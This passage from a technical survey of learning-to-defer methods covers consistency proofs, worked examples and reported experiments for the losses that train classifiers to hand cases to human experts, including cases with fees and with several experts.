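The weights on the logarithms add up to $1 + a$. The derivative with respect to a label's score is $(1 + a)\,p_y - \eta_y$, and for the deferral score it is $(1 + a)\,p_\perp - a$. The average loss is convex in the scores, so it is lowest where all these derivatives are zero:

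$$p_y(x) = \frac{\eta_y(x)}{1 + a}, \qquad p_\perp(x) = \frac{a}{1 + a}.$$

Every share has the same denominator, so the shares have the same order as the posteriors and the expert's accuracy. Choosing the highest share is therefore the optimal rule.

With the earlier posterior of $(0.55, 0.30, 0.15)$ and an expert with accuracy 0.80, 1,000 cases include 550 with label 1, 300 with label 2 and 150 with label 3, and the expert is right on 800 of them. Each optimal share is one of these four counts divided by their sum, 1,800.

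| Option | Weight | Share if $a = 0.80$ | Share if $a = 0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 0.55 | 0.306 | 0.367 |
| Label 2 | 0.30 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| Label 3 | 0.15 | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| Defer | $a$ | 0.444 | 0.333 |

With an accuracy of 0.80 the system defers, and with 0.50 it answers with label 1.

This proves consistency, which assumes unlimited data and a network that can produce any shares at any input. Some plausible losses are inconsistent even under these assumptions. Mozannar and Sontag examined one, adapted from the work of Madras and colleagues, that weights the classifier's cross-entropy loss by the probability that the classifier answers and the expert's error by the probability that the expert answers. When this loss is minimized, the system defers if the entropy of the posterior, which measures how spread out it is, is at least the expert's chance of error. A posterior of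 $(0.90, 0.10)$ has an entropy of 0.33, so the system would defer to an expert who is wrong 20% of the time, although its own best label is wrong only 10% of the time.

### Estimating the expert's accuracy from the deferral share

In the table, an expert with accuracy 0.80 has a deferral share of 0.444. Solving $p_\perp = a/(1+a)$ for $a$ recovers the accuracy:

$$a = \frac{p_\perp}{1 - p_\perp} = \frac{0.444}{0.556} = 0.80.$$

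An expert's accuracy can't exceed 1, so the deferral share is at most one half at the optimum. The softmax doesn't enforce this limit, so a network that hasn't reached the optimum can give deferral a share of 0.60, which implies an expert accuracy of 1.5.

In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right on 75% of images from five classes and 20% of the rest. The network's implied estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped these estimates at 1, the estimates differed from the expert's true accuracy by 7.58 percentage points on average.

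Suppose two labels are equally likely and the expert is always right. The optimal shares are 1/4 for each label and 1/2 for deferral, but shares of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 lead to the same decision. Verma and Nalisnick suggest that training may be reaching solutions like the second, which perform well without being optimal. Using the deferral share itself to estimate how likely the expert is to be right does not solve the problem, since its average error was 37 points in another test with a useful expert.

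A bad estimate does not affect the decision if the options are still in the right order. It matters when someone needs the size of the difference, for example to tell a hospital how risky a referral is, or to choose which films to send to a radiologist who can read only some of them. Even a perfectly trained network can rank films wrongly for the radiologist. Suppose the best label has a posterior of 0.80 on one film and the radiologist is certain to be right, so deferring lowers the chance of error by 0.20. On another film, the best label has a posterior of 0.52 and the radiologist has a 0.70 chance of being right, so deferring lowers the chance of error by 0.18. If the radiologist can read only one film, it should be the first. But at the optimum, the deferral score minus the best label's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.22 for the first film and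 0.30 for the second. Mozannar and Sontag used this difference in scores to rank chest X-rays when they varied coverage.

Verma and Nalisnick's remedy is to replace the softmax with $n + 1$ separate yes-or-no classifiers, an arrangement called one-vs-all. Each label's classifier learns whether that label is correct, and the last one learns whether the expert is right. With $\phi(t) = \log(1 + e^{-t})$, the loss on one case is

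$$\phi(g_y) + \sum_{y' \neq y} \phi(-g_{y'}) + \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\phi(g_\perp) + \mathbb{1}[m \neq y]\,\phi(-g_\perp).$$

The estimate of the expert's accuracy is now $s = 1/(1 + e^{-g_\perp})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. The deferral terms average to $-a \log s - (1-a)\log(1-s)$, which is lowest at $s = a$. Each label's output likewise matches its posterior at the optimum. In our example, the four outputs are 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.80, so choosing the highest again follows the rule.

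On the same CIFAR-10 test, the average error of the estimates fell from 7.58 to 3.01 points. Accuracy did not drop. On hate speech, galaxy photographs and skin lesions, the one-vs-all system did about as well as the softmax version or better. However, a real network's label outputs need not add up to 1, so they don't form a full posterior. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all training might work poorly when data is scarce or some classes are very rare. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization* later showed that an asymmetric version of the softmax also gives valid probabilities.

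### The experiments of 2020

Mozannar and Sontag compared their single network with the confidence method from the hate-speech test, which trains two separate networks.

| Test | Single network | Separate networks | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images | 93.40% | 92.52% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 training images | 70.12% | 62.33% | 55% |
| CIFAR10H, human annotators | 96.29% | 95.09% | 95.22% |

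The expert in the first two rows is the earlier artificial expert, who knows five of the ten classes. With all the training data, the single network's advantage was under one point. When Mozannar and Sontag varied the number of classes the expert knew, the single network was ahead by 0.4 to 1.0 points for two to seven classes and slightly behind for one, eight and nine. They had deliberately weakened the classifier, which scored 90.47% alone. With altered copies of the training images and more tuning, the same kind of network can reach 96.2%, more than either system achieved with the five-class expert.

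The advantage was much larger with 2,000 training images. The separate networks answered 73% of test images themselves and got only 59% of those right. The single network answered 36% and got 72% of those right. With 50,000 training images, the single network answered 71%, while the share answered by the separate networks barely changed. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the difference to having one network to train instead of two. A classifier trained on few images is also often overconfident, which would explain why the separate networks answered so many themselves.

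CIFAR10H contains about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Mozannar and Sontag used half of the images for training and the other half for testing. The 50,000 ordinary training images had no human labels, so they first trained a model to predict when the annotator would be wrong and used its predictions for those images. This works because the only thing the loss uses about the expert's label is whether it was right. The separate networks scored no better than the annotator alone, and the single network scored about a point higher than both.

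The single network achieved this by deferring far more often, on 48% of images against 21% for the separate networks. If each referral had been counted as more than about 0.04 of a mistake, the separate networks would have had the lower average loss, although neither system was trained with a penalty for deferring.

A similar test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who was always right when the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube, and right 70% of the time otherwise. Across five conditions, the single network's highest AUROC was 0.016 to 0.043 above that of the separate networks. The loss adapted from Madras and colleagues did badly on CIFAR-10. When the expert knew seven classes or fewer, the system trained with this loss almost never deferred, because the classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same.

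### When the model is too simple

The proof of consistency relies on choosing the best shares at each input separately. A linear model can't do that because each score is a weighted sum of the input's features, so changing a weight changes the scores of many inputs. Linear models still matter because cases with both a correct label and an expert's answer are expensive to collect, and a common way to need fewer of them is to train only the last, linear layer of an existing network.

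Suppose a hospital has two scanners, and the model's only inputs are which scanner took the image and whether a patch on it is bright or dark. Pneumonia looks dark on scanner A and bright on scanner B. The radiologist reads images from scanner A well but usually misreads those from scanner B.

| Film | Proportion of films | Correct label | Radiologist's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A, bright | 30% | No pneumonia | 100% |
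| Scanner A, dark | 30% | Pneumonia | 100% |
| Scanner B, bright | 20% | Pneumonia | 40% |
| Scanner B, dark | 20% | No pneumonia | 40% |

No linear classifier gets all four kinds right, because brightness would have to count for pneumonia on one scanner and against it on the other. The most accurate one misclassifies only one kind, from scanner B, and has an accuracy of 80%. If the hospital trains this classifier first and then adds the best possible rejector, the rejector sends that kind to the radiologist, who is right on 40% of it, and system accuracy rises to 88%.

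A much less accurate classifier can be part of a perfect system. This classifier answers "pneumonia" whenever the patch is bright, and the rejector sends every film from scanner A to the radiologist. The classifier is right on all films from scanner B and wrong on all films from scanner A, so its accuracy is only 40%, but the system never makes a mistake. If the radiologist were away, the hospital would be much worse off with this classifier than with the first, which would still be right 80% of the time.

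Minimizing Mozannar and Sontag's consistent loss with linear scores doesn't give this solution. The loss's label term counts every film, including those the expert handles perfectly, so scanner A's 60% outweighs scanner B's 40%. The shares at the minimum are:

| Scanner | Correct label | Wrong label | Defer | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Defers, always right |
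| B | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 | Answers, always wrong |

The system's accuracy is 60%, lower than the 80% that the best linear classifier achieves on its own. More data wouldn't help, because this is the exact minimum.

Mozannar and Sontag anticipated the problem with a similar example, in which the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups and a single line probably could not separate the labels in either group. To fix it, they multiply the label term by an adjustable weight in cases where the expert was right. A weight of 1 gives the original loss. With a weight of 0, cases the expert got right contribute only to the deferral score. In the scanner example, the model then learns labels only from films the radiologist got wrong, all of which come from scanner B, and the system becomes perfect.

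One experiment tested this on 200 artificial datasets, each with two groups, ten features and 1,000 training cases. The expert followed the best straight boundary for one group. With a weight of 0, linear models were on average 6.39 points more accurate than separately trained ones (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06), and they matched a system that knew which group each case belonged to. With a weight of 1, which makes the method consistent, they only matched the separately trained models.

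The winning version isn't consistent. If the model can produce any shares, a weight of 0 makes the deferral share equal to $a$ and each label's share equal to the probability that the label is correct and the expert is wrong. With the earlier posterior $(0.55, 0.30, 0.15)$ and an expert who is right 40% of the time whatever the label, the labels' shares are 0.33, 0.18 and 0.09, and the deferral share is 0.40, so the system defers even though label 1 would be right 55% of the time. The best weight therefore depends on how flexible the model is, and Mozannar and Sontag recommend choosing it on separate data. Even for a deep network on CIFAR-10, with the expert who knows five classes, a weight of 0.5 did slightly better than the consistent loss (93.66% against 93.40%).

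### Realizable consistency

Realizable consistency is a more suitable guarantee for a limited model. A surrogate is realizable-consistent for a family of models if, whenever some model in the family gives a system that makes no mistakes, minimising the surrogate over the family also gives a system without mistakes. The scanner example has such a model, but minimising the cross-entropy surrogate does not find it.

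In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues proved that the cross-entropy surrogate lacks this property and proposed a different loss that has it:

$$-2 \log\big(p_y(x) + \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,p_\perp(x)\big).$$

If the expert was wrong, this loss is twice the ordinary cross-entropy loss. If the expert was right, it depends only on the sum of the correct label's share and the deferral share, so the model can put everything on deferral without a penalty. The cross-entropy surrogate would be very large in that case, because the correct label's share would be close to zero.

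The proof starts from the fact that, with logarithms to base 2, the new loss is never smaller than the true loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If a model makes no mistakes, multiplying all its scores by a larger and larger number moves the share of the chosen option toward 1 and the new loss toward zero. The minimum is therefore zero, and a model that reaches it can't make mistakes. The proof applies to linear models, many neural networks, and any other family in which multiplying all the scores by a constant gives another member of the family.

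Mozannar and colleagues also proved that training a linear classifier and a linear rejector together is computationally hard, even when a perfect pair exists. Unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most experts doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%. Without deferral, linear programming can easily find a perfect linear classifier if one exists.

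Training the classifier and rejector together is hard even when the expert always answers "no pneumonia". The system then answers "pneumonia" only if the rejector keeps the film and the classifier labels it "pneumonia", so the positive films must lie where two half-spaces overlap. An efficient training method would therefore also find two half-spaces whose overlap fits any given set of labels whenever a perfect fit exists, and earlier work had shown that problem to be hard.

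For this reason, no convex surrogate can be guaranteed to solve the linear problem unless the two classes are equal. The new loss isn't convex, so gradient descent could get stuck, but it reached zero training error in the linear tests where a perfect pair existed. Mozannar and colleagues also wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises the number of training mistakes exactly but takes too long on large datasets. On artificial data where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, the exact method had an error rate of 11.2% with 1,000 cases, compared with 17.8% for the new loss and 21.4% for the cross-entropy surrogate.

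### Having both guarantees

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is when only mistakes are penalized. However, their proof assumes that the expert is a fixed function of the input, which is not true of an expert with extra information.

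The restriction matters in the following example. Suppose that of 100 films that look alike, 55 have label 1 and 45 have label 2. The radiologist is right on 35 of the first group and 30 of the second, or 65% overall. The system should defer, because its best label is right only 55% of the time. But the average of the 2023 loss is lowest when the shares are 0.40 for label 1, 0.30 for label 2 and 0.30 for deferral, so the system answers with label 1. The cross-entropy surrogate would give deferral the highest share, 0.39.

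Mao and colleagues also give a loss without this problem. They replace the logarithm in the 2023 loss with other decreasing functions, and the simplest choice gives

$$1 - p_y(x) - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,p_\perp(x).$$

The average loss at one input is $1 - \sum_y \eta_y(x)\,p_y(x) - a\,p_\perp(x)$. This is lowest when the option with the largest weight has the whole share, so the system follows the rule whether or not the expert has extra information. The loss is also realizable-consistent. Training with it can be slow, because the gradient for a case nearly vanishes when the correct label and deferral both have tiny shares, and those are the cases where the model most needs to change.

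Mao and colleagues also explain why an earlier kind of guarantee wasn't enough. For the cross-entropy surrogate, it bounds a model's excess risk within a given family, but the bound includes the surrogate's minimizability gap. In ordinary classification that gap is zero when a perfect model exists, but with deferral it may not be. In the scanner example the gap is 0.67, so the bound doesn't rule out the 40% error rate.

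The choice among these losses has made little difference on real data so far. Mao and colleagues compared them on CIFAR10H, on the hate-speech tweets and on COMPASS, a set of criminal records with human predictions of reoffending. The table gives average system accuracy over three runs.

| Loss | CIFAR10H | Hate speech | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy surrogate (2020) | 96.27% | 91.60% | 66.33% |
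| One-vs-all (2022) | 96.25% | 92.18% | 66.33% |
| Realizable-consistent, logarithm (2023) | 96.63% | 91.83% | 66.00% |
| Intermediate version (2024) | 96.80% | 92.20% | 66.17% |
| Version without a logarithm (2024) | 96.57% | 91.97% | 66.83% |

Within each column the results differ by less than one point, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Realizable consistency guarantees something only if a perfect system exists. Accuracies near 66% on COMPASS give no sign of one, so the guarantee may not apply there, even though realizable consistency might be expected to help because the models were linear.

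The surrogates differed more in coverage than in accuracy. On CIFAR10H, the cross-entropy surrogate deferred 36% of images to the expert and the version without a logarithm deferred 23%, with about the same accuracy. When asking a person takes time or money, that difference could matter more than a few tenths of a point of accuracy.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) have since extended realizable consistency to several experts. Their proof needs an extra condition on the function that replaces the logarithm, and the logarithm itself doesn't satisfy it.

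## Training with fees or many experts

The minimum of a consistent loss gives the optimal rule, but a network trained on limited data may not get close to that minimum. Fees and extra experts can make training much harder, even though they barely complicate the optimal rule.

### How a fee blurs the target

In Mozannar and Sontag's general loss, each option's weight is the highest cost among the options minus that option's own cost. If a mistake costs 1 and the expert charges a fee of 0.2, the weights are as follows.

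| Option | Cost if the expert is right | Weight | Cost if the expert is wrong | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Each wrong label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Defer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |

If the expert is wrong, deferring is penalized more than predicting a wrong label, so every wrong label gets a weight of 0.2. The loss is then lower when the network assigns some probability to labels that are wrong according to the training data.

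The effect grows with the number of labels. If an input's label is certain and the expert always gets it wrong, then with $n$ labels the weights add up to $1 + 0.2n$.

| Number of labels | Optimal share of the correct label | Optimal share of each wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.143 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.010 |

The correct label always has the highest share, so the loss is still consistent. But with 100 labels, its lead is less than 0.05, and a network trained on few examples can easily rank another label first.

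In 2022, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, traced poor results with fees to underfitting. They paired a small image network with a larger one as the expert on CIFAR-100 and varied the fee from 0 to 1. As the fee rose, the small network underfit, becoming less accurate even on its training images. Their version of the loss gives weight to wrong labels on every image, whereas the original does so only where the expert errs. They also found underfitting when they added fees to the one-vs-all loss.

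### Adding the fee after training

Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two remedies that keep the fee from affecting the label scores. One is to train the network without a fee and add the fee when the system decides whether to defer. The network has a softmax over the labels and a separate yes-or-no output that estimates whether the expert will be right. For our first chest film, a well-trained network would estimate a 0.30 chance of error for its best label and 0.15 for the radiologist. The system then defers if the fee is below the difference, 0.15, and the hospital can change the fee without retraining the network.

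The other remedy freezes the classifier $h$ and trains only a deferral score $r(x)$, deferring when it is positive. With fee $\beta$ and $\phi(t) = \log(1 + e^{-t})$ as before, the loss on one case is

$$\mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y]\,\phi(r(x)) + \big(\mathbb{1}[m \neq y] + \beta\big)\,\phi(-r(x)).$$

At the optimum, $1/(1+e^{-r(x)})$ equals the classifier's expected cost divided by the sum of the classifier's and expert's expected costs. For the film with a fee of 0.05, this is $0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60$, so the system defers. With a fee of 0.20, it is $0.30/(0.30 + 0.35) = 0.46$, so the system answers.

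In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the expert was a network trained on only some of the classes, both remedies beat the earlier losses at most rates of deferral. The gains were largest when fees were high and the system deferred few images, where the earlier losses did worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. Adding the fee afterwards did slightly better than training a deferral score on these datasets, but worse on artificial data where a linear model couldn't estimate the posterior well.

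*Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the loss so that the whole system can still train at once. The decision to defer compares the expert only with the best label, so only that label needs the extra weight. The best label is unknown during training, so the loss gives the extra weight to the label that currently has the highest score. In the example with 100 labels, the correct label's optimal share rises from 0.057 to 1. The paper proves that the change preserves consistency for the cross-entropy surrogate, the one-vs-all loss and the asymmetric softmax.

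They tested it on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who was right on 94% of images from half the classes and guessed on the rest. The table gives the average total of mistakes and fees per 100 images, counting each mistake as 1.

| Fee | Cross-entropy, original | Cross-entropy, corrected | One-vs-all, original | One-vs-all, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.2 | 20.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| 0.2 | 25.4 | 22.4 | 31.5 | 23.6 |
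| 0.3 | 31.7 | 23.8 | 42.7 | 24.0 |
| 0.4 | 35.3 | 24.4 | 50.7 | 25.2 |

At a fee of 0.4, the original and corrected cross-entropy systems deferred almost equally often, so fees explain only about 0.4 points of the 10.9-point difference between them, and mistakes explain the rest. As the theory predicts, the differences were smaller on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes instead of 100.

### What extra experts do to the shares

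Training can also suffer when nobody charges a fee. With several experts, the cross-entropy surrogate adds a term for each expert who was right:

$$-\log p_y(x) - \sum_{j > n} \mathbb{1}[m_j = y]\,\log p_j(x).$$

At the optimum, the shares are the labels' posteriors and the experts' accuracies, each divided by their total, which is 1 plus the sum of the accuracies. Adding an exact copy of an expert leaves the optimal rule unchanged but shrinks every existing share. The table uses the earlier posterior of $(0.55, 0.30, 0.15)$ and copies of one expert with accuracy 0.80.

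| Copies | Divisor | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.306 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.212 | 0.115 | 0.058 | 0.308 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 0.074 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.108 |
| 20 | 17 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.047 |

The best choice is always to defer, but label 1's lead over label 2 falls from 0.139 to 0.015. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) attribute the underfitting they observed to this narrowing.

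Flattening is probably not the whole explanation, because the ratio between any two shares is the same in every row, and so is the difference between the scores that produce them. But a fee does bring the labels' optimal scores closer together.

The number of experts who are right also changes the size of the training steps. If $N$ experts are right on a film, a gradient descent step changes the correct label's score in proportion to $1 - (1+N)\,p_y$. Suppose the correct label has a share of 0.30. If no expert is right, the expression equals 0.70 and the score rises. If eight experts are right, it equals $1 - 9 \times 0.30 = -1.7$, and the score falls more than twice as fast as it rose in the first case. Easy films that everyone reads correctly can therefore dominate training while lowering the score of the label the classifier should learn.

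Liu and colleagues tested the problem on ImageNet with simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was right on at least 85% of images from five breeds and 75% of images of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. They also used MiceBone, a dataset of microscope images with labels from eight human annotators. The table gives system error rates, averaged over three runs, for their method (PiCCE) and the usual losses.

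| Loss | ImageNet, 4 experts | ImageNet, 20 experts | MiceBone, 2 experts | MiceBone, 8 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.74% | 48.00% | 15.17% | 16.72% |
| PiCCE with cross-entropy | 42.10% | 41.32% | 15.23% | 13.35% |
| One-vs-all | 45.77% | 66.56% | 14.91% | 16.72% |
| PiCCE with one-vs-all | 42.41% | 42.25% | 14.06% | 13.03% |

Extra experts can't make the optimal rule worse, so the rising error rates in the first and third rows are failures of training. Flattening can't explain the one-vs-all result, because the label estimates that minimize that loss are the posterior probabilities, however many experts there are. The error may rise because the loss adds up all the experts' terms, which may then outweigh the label terms in training the layers that experts and labels share.

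### Rewarding one correct expert

PiCCE, short for "pick the confident and correct expert", rewards only the correct expert with the highest current score on each training case. Liu and colleagues first considered rewarding the highest-scoring expert overall, if that expert was right. That loss would jump whenever the top-scoring expert changed from a correct one to an incorrect one or back, so gradient descent would work badly. Choosing only among correct experts removes the jump.

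The divisor is now 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it never exceeds 2. Exact copies of an expert are right in the same cases, so adding them doesn't change this probability. In the example, label 1 therefore keeps its share of 0.306 with 20 copies.

The consistency guarantee requires a single best expert. Adding that expert to any group of the others must raise the chance that at least one member is right by more than adding a different expert would. Liu and colleagues call this condition mild. It holds, for example, if one expert is at least as accurate as the others on every class and more accurate on at least one, and the experts' answers are independent given the label.

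PiCCE can fail to choose the best expert when other experts complement each other. Suppose pneumonia and no pneumonia are equally likely. One expert always answers "pneumonia", another always answers "no pneumonia", and a radiologist is right on 75% of films with either label. The system should ask the radiologist. But one of the two fixed experts is always right, so PiCCE's loss can be minimized without the radiologist. With the cross-entropy version, the average loss is 2.77 when both labels and both fixed experts have a share of one quarter each, and at least 2.82 when the radiologist has the highest share among the experts. Training to the minimum therefore gives a system that is right half the time. Real experts are rarely this rigid, but two specialists with opposite strengths could keep a good generalist from being chosen in the same way.

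Montreuil and colleagues object that PiCCE lowers the scores of correct experts who don't already have the highest score. Suppose two experts are both right on a film and have shares of 0.20 and 0.18. The change in the first expert's score is proportional to $1 - 2 \times 0.20 = 0.60$, and the change in the second's is proportional to $-2 \times 0.18 = -0.36$. A small initial lead can therefore become permanent. This is especially a problem for a rare specialist, because a generalist has more chances to take the lead. In one of their synthetic tests, where the specialist and another expert were both right, the PiCCE system never chose the specialist.

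### A separate output for each expert

The alternative that Montreuil and colleagues propose keeps experts out of the softmax altogether. A softmax over the $n$ labels gives shares $p_y$, and each expert $j$ has a separate output $u_j$ between 0 and 1. The loss on one case is

$$-\log p_y - \frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j}\Big(\mathbb{1}[m_j = y]\log u_j + \mathbb{1}[m_j \neq y]\log(1-u_j)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the total weight on the experts. At the optimum, the label shares equal the posterior and each $u_j$ equals the accuracy of expert $j$, so the system chooses the largest number. With 20 copies of the expert in the example, the label shares stay at 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and every copy has an output of 0.80. If an expert was right, training always raises that expert's output, whatever the others did.

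With one expert and $\lambda = 1$, this is the loss that Narasimhan and colleagues minimised before adding the fee. The new parts are the average over several experts and the analysis of why the separation helps.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that the system's excess risk is at most

$$\max\Big\{\sqrt{2},\ \sqrt{2J/\lambda}\Big\}\,\sqrt{\text{excess surrogate loss}}.$$

The factor is $\sqrt{2}$ for any number of experts if $\lambda = J$, but 8 for 32 experts if $\lambda = 1$. A larger $\lambda$ also magnifies errors in the experts' outputs, which count towards the excess surrogate loss, so it is not always better.

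Each simulated expert in the CIFAR-10 test was equally accurate on every image, and none was more than 69% accurate. Whenever a weaker expert was right, all the stronger ones were too, so the weaker ones were redundant.

| Training loss | System accuracy, 8 experts | System accuracy, 32 experts | Classifier's own accuracy, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.8% |
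| Ordinary classifier, no deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 81.5% | 71.2% | 87.2% |

PiCCE's performance stayed steady as the pool of experts grew, as Liu and colleagues would expect, but it was low. It sent more than a third of the images to experts who were much less accurate than the classifier. Its consistency condition holds in this test, so the problem is in training, not in where the loss has its minimum. The asymmetric softmax gives correct probabilities at its optimum, but its expert outputs depend on the label scores, so errors about many experts can disturb the classifier.

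With human annotators on CIFAR10H, the differences were much smaller. Averaged over five random selections of annotators' answers, separate outputs scored 96.0–96.1% and PiCCE scored 95.5–95.7%. The gap between them was about as large as the variation between selections.

Covertype is a task of predicting forest type from map data, here with five pretrained models as experts. The system with separate outputs was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary classifier and 90.8% for PiCCE. However, its classifier alone was 94.1% accurate, so the system would have done better if it had never deferred. Training with experts helped the classifier, but the routing was still poor.

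### The 36 matched comparisons

Montreuil and colleagues also tested whether their advantage came from the loss or from the network design. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothes, with eight simulated specialists who were right on 90% of images in their own classes and 10% of the rest. They made pools of 16 and 32 by copying the specialists' answers. They then compared the separate-output loss with the cross-entropy surrogate in 36 pairs of runs, one for each combination of three network designs, three pool sizes and four random seeds.

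The separate-output loss was more accurate than cross-entropy in all 36 comparisons. Across all designs and pool sizes, its lowest average accuracy was 95.4%, while the highest for cross-entropy was 93.5%. It still led by 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points when labels and experts had separate networks, so shared layers can't explain the advantage.

The 36 pairs reuse the same data, so they are not independent tests, and they don't include PiCCE. They also provide little evidence about the effect of copying specialists, because cross-entropy was already about two points behind with the original eight and lost at most another point when they were copied.

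A separate test on the same images did include PiCCE. With eight experts and no fees, the error rate was 4.1% for separate outputs, 4.7% for one-vs-all, 6.3% for PiCCE and 7.0% for cross-entropy. The researchers then added fees. At the highest setting, fees ranged from 0.10 to 0.80 depending on the expert, and separate outputs had an average cost of 0.082, only slightly below the 0.084 for a classifier that never deferred. Every other method had a higher average cost than that classifier.

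These results favour separate outputs over PiCCE, but Montreuil and colleagues did not test either method on MiceBone, where Liu and colleagues had their clearest success with human experts.

### Training in two stages

Training the classifier before the deferral rule keeps fees and extra experts from affecting the classifier. With separate outputs and no shared layers, the loss splits into one part for the classifier and one for the experts, so training them together has the same set of solutions as training them one after the other. On Fashion-MNIST, the results of the two methods differed by less than 0.1 points.

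Sharing layers and training everything at once was 0.3 to 0.5 points better, presumably because information about the experts' mistakes also helps the network recognise clothes. An earlier two-stage loss that trains the router directly on costs did about five points worse than separate outputs, although nobody had tuned its settings. It was also slightly less accurate than its own frozen classifier.

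The main drawback of training in two stages is that the classifier can't specialise in the cases the experts find hard. In the scanner example, training the classifier first limited the system to 88% accuracy, even though a perfect pair existed. Errors in the frozen classifier also carry over to the final system. However, a hospital that hires another radiologist can keep the classifier and train only one new output.

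### Collecting the experts' answers

All these losses assume that every expert has answered every training case. PiCCE uses only one expert's reward per case, but it still requires knowing which experts were right. Only eight of MiceBone's 79 annotators had labelled every image, so Liu and colleagues used those eight. The 5,697 training images required 45,576 expert answers, or about 760 hours of work at one minute per answer.

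Leaving out some expert answers is risky with the cross-entropy surrogate, because a missing answer has the same effect as a wrong one. If an expert with accuracy 0.80 has answered for only a random half of the films, the expert's weight falls to 0.40. A system whose best label has a posterior of 0.55 would then answer by itself when it should defer to the expert.

With separate outputs, training can skip the terms for missing answers, and the optimum for each output is still that expert's accuracy. This works only if, among films that look alike to the system, the choice of which films an expert reads doesn't depend on whether that expert would be right. If a department gives its specialist the cases that others found difficult, and the system can't detect why they were difficult, the system will underestimate the specialist. Montreuil and colleagues don't analyze missing answers, but they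 cite separate work on missing annotations and on deferral with a budget.

Fees can reduce the number of expert answers needed. If a film's best label has a 3% chance of error and the lowest expert fee is 0.05, even a perfect expert isn't worth asking. A hospital that trains the classifier first can therefore collect expert readings only for films on which the classifier's chance of error exceeds the lowest fee. If that were 40% of films, a project like MiceBone would need about 18,000 answers instead of 45,576. But if the classifier is overconfident, the hospital would miss films that do need an expert, so it should also pay for readings of a random sample of the films that the classifier labels with high confidence.
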